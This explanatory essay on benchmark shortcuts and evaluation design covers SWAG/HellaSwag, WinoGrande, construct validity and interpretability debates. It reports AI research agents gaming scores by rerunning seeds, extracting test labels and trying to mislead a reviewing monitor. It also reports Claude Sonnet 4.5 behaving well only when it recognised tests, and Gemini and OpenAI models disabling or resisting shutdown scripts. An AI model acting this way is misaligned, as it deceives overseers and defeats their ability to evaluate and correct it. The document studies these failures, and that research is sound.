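- **Choosing lucky runs.** They trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best, and used it to train the next one.
- **Extracting labels.** They submitted the same predictions twice with one answer changed. Whichever version scored higher revealed the correct label. They used this on the five examples they were least sure about.

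A sensible engineer would run the code to find out whether a program works. Doing so is a shortcut here only because the researchers wanted to learn about weak supervision, an aim the scoring program could not take into account. Extracting labels is much harder to defend than running the code.

Choosing lucky runs is the hardest of the four to rule out. If 100 equally good models differ only by chance, the best will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the test set was no longer truly held out. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still gamed the score.

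The 0.97 reflects more than luck on one test. The researchers had used the chat data for the main experiment because it was harder to game than the mathematics and programming data. When they applied the best method to those two datasets, adjusting its settings but not its design, it worked on both. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on programming. They also tried another of the top ideas on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect that they had not drawn out enough of the larger model's knowledge.

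New test data doesn't always expose a shortcut either. The mathematics and programming tests included questions that were harder or came from different sources. The methods that exploited patterns in the data also worked on these questions, presumably because the questions contained the same patterns.

### A hidden benchmark for ten alignment failures

A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, closed several of these routes. Its agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, developed training methods against ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions and never saw the test questions, so they had no answers to flip. Before each training run, a monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test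 data or copied a stronger model.

For each fault, the agents tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once. A method's score was the geometric mean of the fractions of the possible improvement it achieved on each benchmark. If a method achieves 0.9 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third, the ordinary average is 0.6, but the geometric mean is 0. A method that exploits a quirk of one benchmark therefore scores 0 unless it also improves results on all the others. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, their methods did not generalise.

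Each fault also had a benchmark that the agents could not see. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten faults. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so those benchmarks were no longer an independent check on the chosen methods. They used Petri for that check instead. Petri is an automated auditor that generates new situations and holds conversations with the model. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every fault and conversation length. The methods also kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger.

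The agents still tried to cheat. A second monitor read the records after each run, including the agents' reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten it had made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan (some cases fit more than one category). Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. Wen and colleagues did not publish a comparable rate, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the stricter setup. The count includes only the cheating the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

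The safeguard against damaging the models' other abilities was the weakest. It rejected a method only if performance on a general test fell by a statistically significant amount, and with about 200 questions per test, a drop of up to 11 to 13 points could pass. The selected methods made all ten models worse at following precise instructions, and for five of the faults the loss was between 9.5 and 12 points. This could happen without the agents cheating, because they only had to raise a score while staying within a loose limit.

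Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, whose ideas did worse than the agents' on all seven faults they addressed. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Here the agent was optimising for the Petri audit itself, which the main study had used as an independent check.

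## Judging a surprising solution and repairing the problem

When a solver does far better than expected, the designer has to decide what to conclude from the solution and whether to change the problem. Four steps help with the first decision:

1. Find the property of the setup that the solution uses.
2. Remove that property, change as little else as possible, and run the solution again.
3. Change the size of the problem or the distribution of its instances.
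4. Ask whether the property exists in the real case that the problem stands for.

### How BERT finished the sentence

*SWAG* (2018) is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday events. Each question describes a moment in a video and offers four endings. One is the video's real next caption, and a language model wrote the other three. People chose correctly 88% of the time, while the best early models stayed below 60%. Then BERT, a language model from Google, reached more than 86%. This was puzzling because BERT had learned from books and Wikipedia, not video captions. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why it did so well.

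They first trained and tested BERT without the description of the moment, and its accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 74.8%. Guessing would give 25%. When they kept the description but shuffled the words of each ending, accuracy fell by less than ten points. With no description and shuffled endings, BERT still got 60.4%. Nobody can work out what happens next without knowing what has just happened, so the endings must have given away many of the answers. The machine-written endings differed in style from the human-written ones.

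A test like this reveals a cue and shows how much of the problem a model could solve with it. It doesn't prove that BERT used the cue when it also had the description, because the researchers trained BERT afresh for each version. If a search finds no cue, the solution could still rely on one. SWAG's creators had already selected its endings to fool four simple models based on differences in style, and BERT picked up differences that those models had missed.

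To remove the cue, Zellers and colleagues needed wrong endings that BERT couldn't recognise by their style. They first used the language model that had written SWAG's endings, replacing those BERT easily recognised with others from the same model. BERT's accuracy never fell much below 75%, so most of that model's output must have had a recognisable style. With endings from GPT, an early OpenAI model that wrote better, BERT's accuracy on video captions fell below 30%.

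After people had removed the endings that sounded realistic, BERT scored 47.3% on the finished dataset, HellaSwag, while people scored 95.6%. The human score is needed because a solution would also fail if the change had made the problem unsolvable. Part of BERT's drop was guaranteed, since the researchers had picked endings to fool it. An older system that played no part in the selection gives better evidence: its score fell from 59% to 33.3%. HellaSwag also added how-to articles, but BERT did little better on the video captions alone (51.7%). If BERT had kept its old score, that would have suggested it didn't need this cue, though it might have found another.

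The next check is to test the solution on a different distribution. A copy of BERT trained on SWAG scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, and only 28% on its how-to articles, a kind of text not found in SWAG. That is barely better than guessing, so most of what it had learned applied only to SWAG. A smaller drop would be harder to interpret, because a solver can also do worse on an unfamiliar subject without having used a shortcut. Even BERT trained on HellaSwag lost about five points on activities and topics that weren't in its training data. And a solution that still works may be using the same cue in the new data, as the agents of Wen and colleagues did on harder mathematics questions. Changing the size of the problem can be just as informative. In ARC's estimation contest, formulas did worse than sampling on deep networks but better on wider, shallower ones.

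The last step needs no experiment. A household robot that has to predict what a wet dog will do next isn't choosing between one sentence by a human and three by a weak language model. It can't use BERT's cue, so BERT's 86% is very poor evidence of common sense. If the real task had been to detect machine-written text, the designer would have wanted BERT to use that cue.

### Filtering out the easy items

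HellaSwag repairs the problem with adversarial filtering. The designer splits the questions at random, trains a model on one part to tell real endings from generated ones, and replaces the generated endings that the model easily spots in the other part. The designer repeats this with new splits until the model's accuracy stops falling. People then check the questions and throw out any "wrong" ending that sounds realistic.

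In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) used a version that deletes whole questions. They started from the Winograd Schema Challenge, 273 problems in which the solver has to work out what a pronoun refers to. For example, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large. If "large" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase instead of the trophy. Each problem has a twin like this, which should make word associations useless, but some problems could still be solved that way. In a related collection, lions eat zebras because "they" are predators, and a solver only has to know that "predators" goes with "lions".

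Paid workers wrote about 38,000 new pairs of twins, and other workers checked them. The filter, AFLite, then worked as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on 6,000 of the questions, and discard those questions.
2. Use RoBERTa to turn every remaining question into a list of numbers.
3. Train 64 simple linear classifiers, each on a random 10,000 questions, and have each one answer the rest.
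4. Delete up to 500 of the questions that the classifiers answer most reliably, provided at least 75% of the answers to each were right.
5. Repeat the last two steps until a round deletes fewer than 500.

Filtering removed about 31,000 questions and left 12,282. In one deleted pair, a monkey loves the balls and ignores the blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A solver can match "exciting" to the balls he loves and "dull" to the blocks he ignores. In a pair that survived, Robert woke at nine and Samuel woke at six, and the solver must decide which of them had less time to get ready for school. The best model got 79.1% of the filtered questions right, compared with 94.0% for people.

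Sakaguchi and colleagues also measured how differently the two possible answers were distributed in RoBERTa's embeddings. The measure started at 2.53. Deleting questions at random lowered it to 2.51, a filter based on single words lowered it to 2.42, and AFLite lowered it to 0.12. But AFLite had used the same embeddings to choose which questions to delete, so a better model might still find patterns that those embeddings don't show.

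Better models soon raised scores on both benchmarks. Zellers and colleagues had estimated that, without better algorithms or hardware, reaching human accuracy on HellaSwag would take a billion hours on one graphics processor. RoBERTa scored 85.2% two months after the HellaSwag paper appeared, and GPT-4 scored 95.3% in March 2023, about the same as people. On WinoGrande, a system called UNICORN reached 91.2%, "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning", according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). *WinoWhat* (2025) lists GPT-4 at 87.5%, and *Concept-Reversed Winograd Schema Challenge* (2024) concludes that language models easily overcame the difficulty the filter added.

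We can't tell from those scores whether the later models reasoned or found subtler cues. Zellers and colleagues expected this uncertainty and proposed building a new dataset each time it arose, using the strongest available models to write and filter the wrong endings. Their method works only while models write endings that people recognize as nonsense but other models mistake for real ones. Current language models seldom write such nonsense unless asked, so designers would now need another source of wrong endings.

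### What remains after filtering

Filtering out the questions that a current model answers correctly also changes what the problem measures. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. If the filtering model is good at a necessary skill, the filter deletes the questions that test that skill, and a new model can lack it without losing points. The new model can even score well by making different mistakes from the filtering model, because the filter has deleted the questions that would expose its own mistakes.

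Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* by filtering four datasets with each of 18 models in turn. On MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset that simple classifiers can partly solve from one sentence of each pair, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, only slightly better than guessing. The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filter, though this may be partly noise, because a few questions can change the order of models that all score between 35% and 45%. Models that came from the same pretrained model as the filter did disproportionately badly.

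Human annotators had disagreed on an unusually large share of the remaining questions. A model can fail a question because it is hard or because its label is doubtful, and the filter keeps both kinds. If 50 of 1,000 questions are mislabelled and the filter deletes 800 correctly labelled ones, the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 25%. Comparisons between good models then depend heavily on mislabelled questions.

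In WinoGrande, filtering also removed a safeguard from many questions. A solver that ignores the decisive word gives the same answer to both twins and so gets one of them wrong, but AFLite often deleted one twin and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues put the share of questions without a twin at about a third, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* puts it at slightly more than half.

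HellaSwag has received similar criticism. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) examines it for nonsensical text and for questions that a solver can answer without the description. Nonsensical text is most damaging in the description or the right answer. Developers still often include HellaSwag in their reports on new models.

A designer who knows the cue should remove it at its source, as Zellers and colleagues did by changing the model that wrote the endings, or disrupt it with noise, as in problems with a planted answer. Filtering makes more sense when nobody knows what the cue is. Even then, the designer should also report scores on the unfiltered set, have people recheck the remaining questions, and either delete both questions in a twin pair or keep both.

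### Does the problem measure what its name suggests?

Even after the designer removes every known cue, a problem may measure something other than what they intended. Psychologists have had the same difficulty with traits such as personality, which nobody can measure directly. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed the construct validity of language model benchmarks. They started from 46,114 papers at leading conferences and searched the titles and abstracts for keywords, which left 2,189. A language model and then 29 experts removed the unsuitable ones, and the experts examined the remaining 445. Almost all had a weakness somewhere:

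| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions were for concepts whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness. The figures are approximate because two experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). The sample also left out benchmarks that companies had released without peer review.

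The review includes an example of the risk in borrowing problems from elsewhere. AIME is a mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model that does well on it may still fail when the numbers are larger. The questions were sound for their original purpose, and the convenient numbers became a problem only when someone reused the questions to test models.

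Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, most of them familiar precautions such as defining the target, checking for leaked answers and reporting uncertainty. Less obviously, they advise the designer to read the wrong answers and ask whether the solver failed at the thing being tested or at something else, such as the required output format. If most failures come from formatting, a higher score may only mean that the solver has become better at formatting its answers.

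Another check is to use several tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and that the pattern should distinguish this ability from others. For mechanistic anomaly detection, a designer could build three problems in which a model's reason for its output changes in three unrelated ways, and a fourth in which only the look of the input changes. A detector that flags the changes in the first three problems but not the fourth is probably detecting the change of reason. If it flags all four, it may just be detecting unusual inputs.

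### The cropped photographs

People can agree on how a solution works and still disagree about whether it counts. One example is the discussion of HappyFaces, an image benchmark that the company Aligned AI introduced in its 2022 *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. In the labelled photographs, every smiling face has "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling one has "SAD", so the labels don't determine whether an algorithm should classify the faces or the words. The algorithm also gets unlabelled photographs, some of which combine a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". It must use them to produce two classifiers, one for each feature, so that a person can say which was intended.

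The fewer conflicting photographs an algorithm needs, the better. Aligned AI's own method scored 0.925 when 10% of the unlabelled photographs were conflicting. Scores below 0.75 mean little, because an algorithm that learned only to read the word and used that answer for both classifiers would average 0.75. It would be right every time about the words and half the time about the faces.

In the comments, someone asked how to stop entrants from cropping the photographs and training one classifier on the part with the face and the other on the part with the word. Someone replied that entrants could be asked not to cheat this way, since they would be using their own knowledge of what the features were. Another commenter, Koen, agreed that this would be cheating on a benchmark meant to test general abilities, but added that a customer buying a safety product from a startup would want it to contain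 a lot of knowledge about the problem, and that using such knowledge is an expected part of safety engineering.

Aligned AI agreed that companies should employ engineers who know the subject, but said it had meant the benchmark as a toy model of a tool that detects when features that used to occur together unexpectedly stop doing so after a model is in use. Koen accepted this. It rules out cropping, because nobody can crop a photograph around a feature they don't yet know about. A solution can fairly use an engineer's knowledge if the engineer will also have that knowledge in the real case.

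Koen had also described a shortcut that needs no such knowledge. It sorts the unlabelled photographs into four clusters by general similarity, then uses the labelled ones to identify the happy cluster $A$ and the sad cluster $B$. That leaves clusters $C$ and $D$. Grouping $A$ with $C$ gives one classifier, and grouping $A$ with $D$ gives the other. Koen didn't expect this to win, because the clustering step ignores some of the information in the labels.

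The solution also depends on there being only two features, which a designer can check by changing the size of the problem. With two features, both possible groupings are right, so the algorithm doesn't need a way to rule out wrong ones. Adding a third feature, such as a hat that all the happy people in the labelled set wear and none of the sad ones do, produces eight clusters. Three of the six unknown clusters belong with $A$, so there are 20 possible groupings, and only three of them correspond to a real feature.

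Cropping is easier to prevent. One commenter mentioned Waterbirds, an image dataset in which the solver must classify a bird as a land or water species regardless of the background. The bird is in front of the background, so no fixed crop will separate the two.

### Should the method matter at all?

Some researchers would stop asking whether a solution took the intended route. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the company's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how neural networks work internally, gave up trying to reverse-engineer them completely. Nanda (2025) presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now picks a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger goal. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning,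 and uses complicated ones only when those fail.

This moves the burden from the method to the choice of task. Before starting, researchers should ask whether success would convince them that they had made progress on the larger goal, and choose another task if it wouldn't.

The Google DeepMind team's main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, a much more elaborate technique that researchers had spent years developing, did no better. The Google DeepMind team notes that the direction might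 also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, but doesn't think this happened.

In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down while it still had mathematics problems to finish. The researchers read its reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that the shutdown came first, it always complied, so they didn't need to analyze its activations. But a simple fix may not work on other models. A different research group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

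Google DeepMind warns that researchers can overfit to a proxy task. A lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team admires an exercise in which researchers had to find a hidden goal that others had trained into a model, but it also has doubts about it. The researchers received a dataset that included the suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search". A model that developed a hidden goal on its own might have no such documents in its training data.

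The opposing case appeared the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal opinion from a member of OpenAI's interpretability team. If researchers don't know why a method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. The post compares using such a method to fixing broken software by changing settings that sound relevant until the fault goes away. Future AI systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, so researchers need knowledge that will still apply to them. On this view, a method that succeeds through a cue found only in the toy problem teaches researchers nothing about a system without that cue.

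One critic replied that no one can fully understand a model, because it contains too much of the world's detail for any person to hold in mind. To be sure of even one answer about it, someone would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. The critic still thought many of the ambitious projects were more likely than pragmatic ones to remain useful for very different systems. Another commenter worried that the more developers rely on a simple signal, the more they encourage models to hide it.

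Both camps can reject relearning as an answer to deceptive alignment, because ARC's backdoor game is a poor proxy for that problem and relearning doesn't help anyone understand how a model works. They disagree about methods that take little effort and succeed on good proxies, such as subtracting a direction from Sonnet 4.5.

How much that matters depends on whether anyone would notice the method failing. If a new drug detector stops working, someone will eventually find drugs it missed. If subtracting the direction stops working on a later model, the model will recognise its tests again and behave well, so its misbehaviour rate will return to 0%, the same as an aligned model's. Understanding the solution is therefore much more important for problems like this than for Gemini's confusion about shutdown, where researchers could see at once whether their fix had worked.

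Researchers can get some warning without understanding the whole network. If the lie detector fails when they remove the explicit admissions from its test cases, it will probably also fail on any model that stops making such admissions. They can then check how often each new model still makes them.
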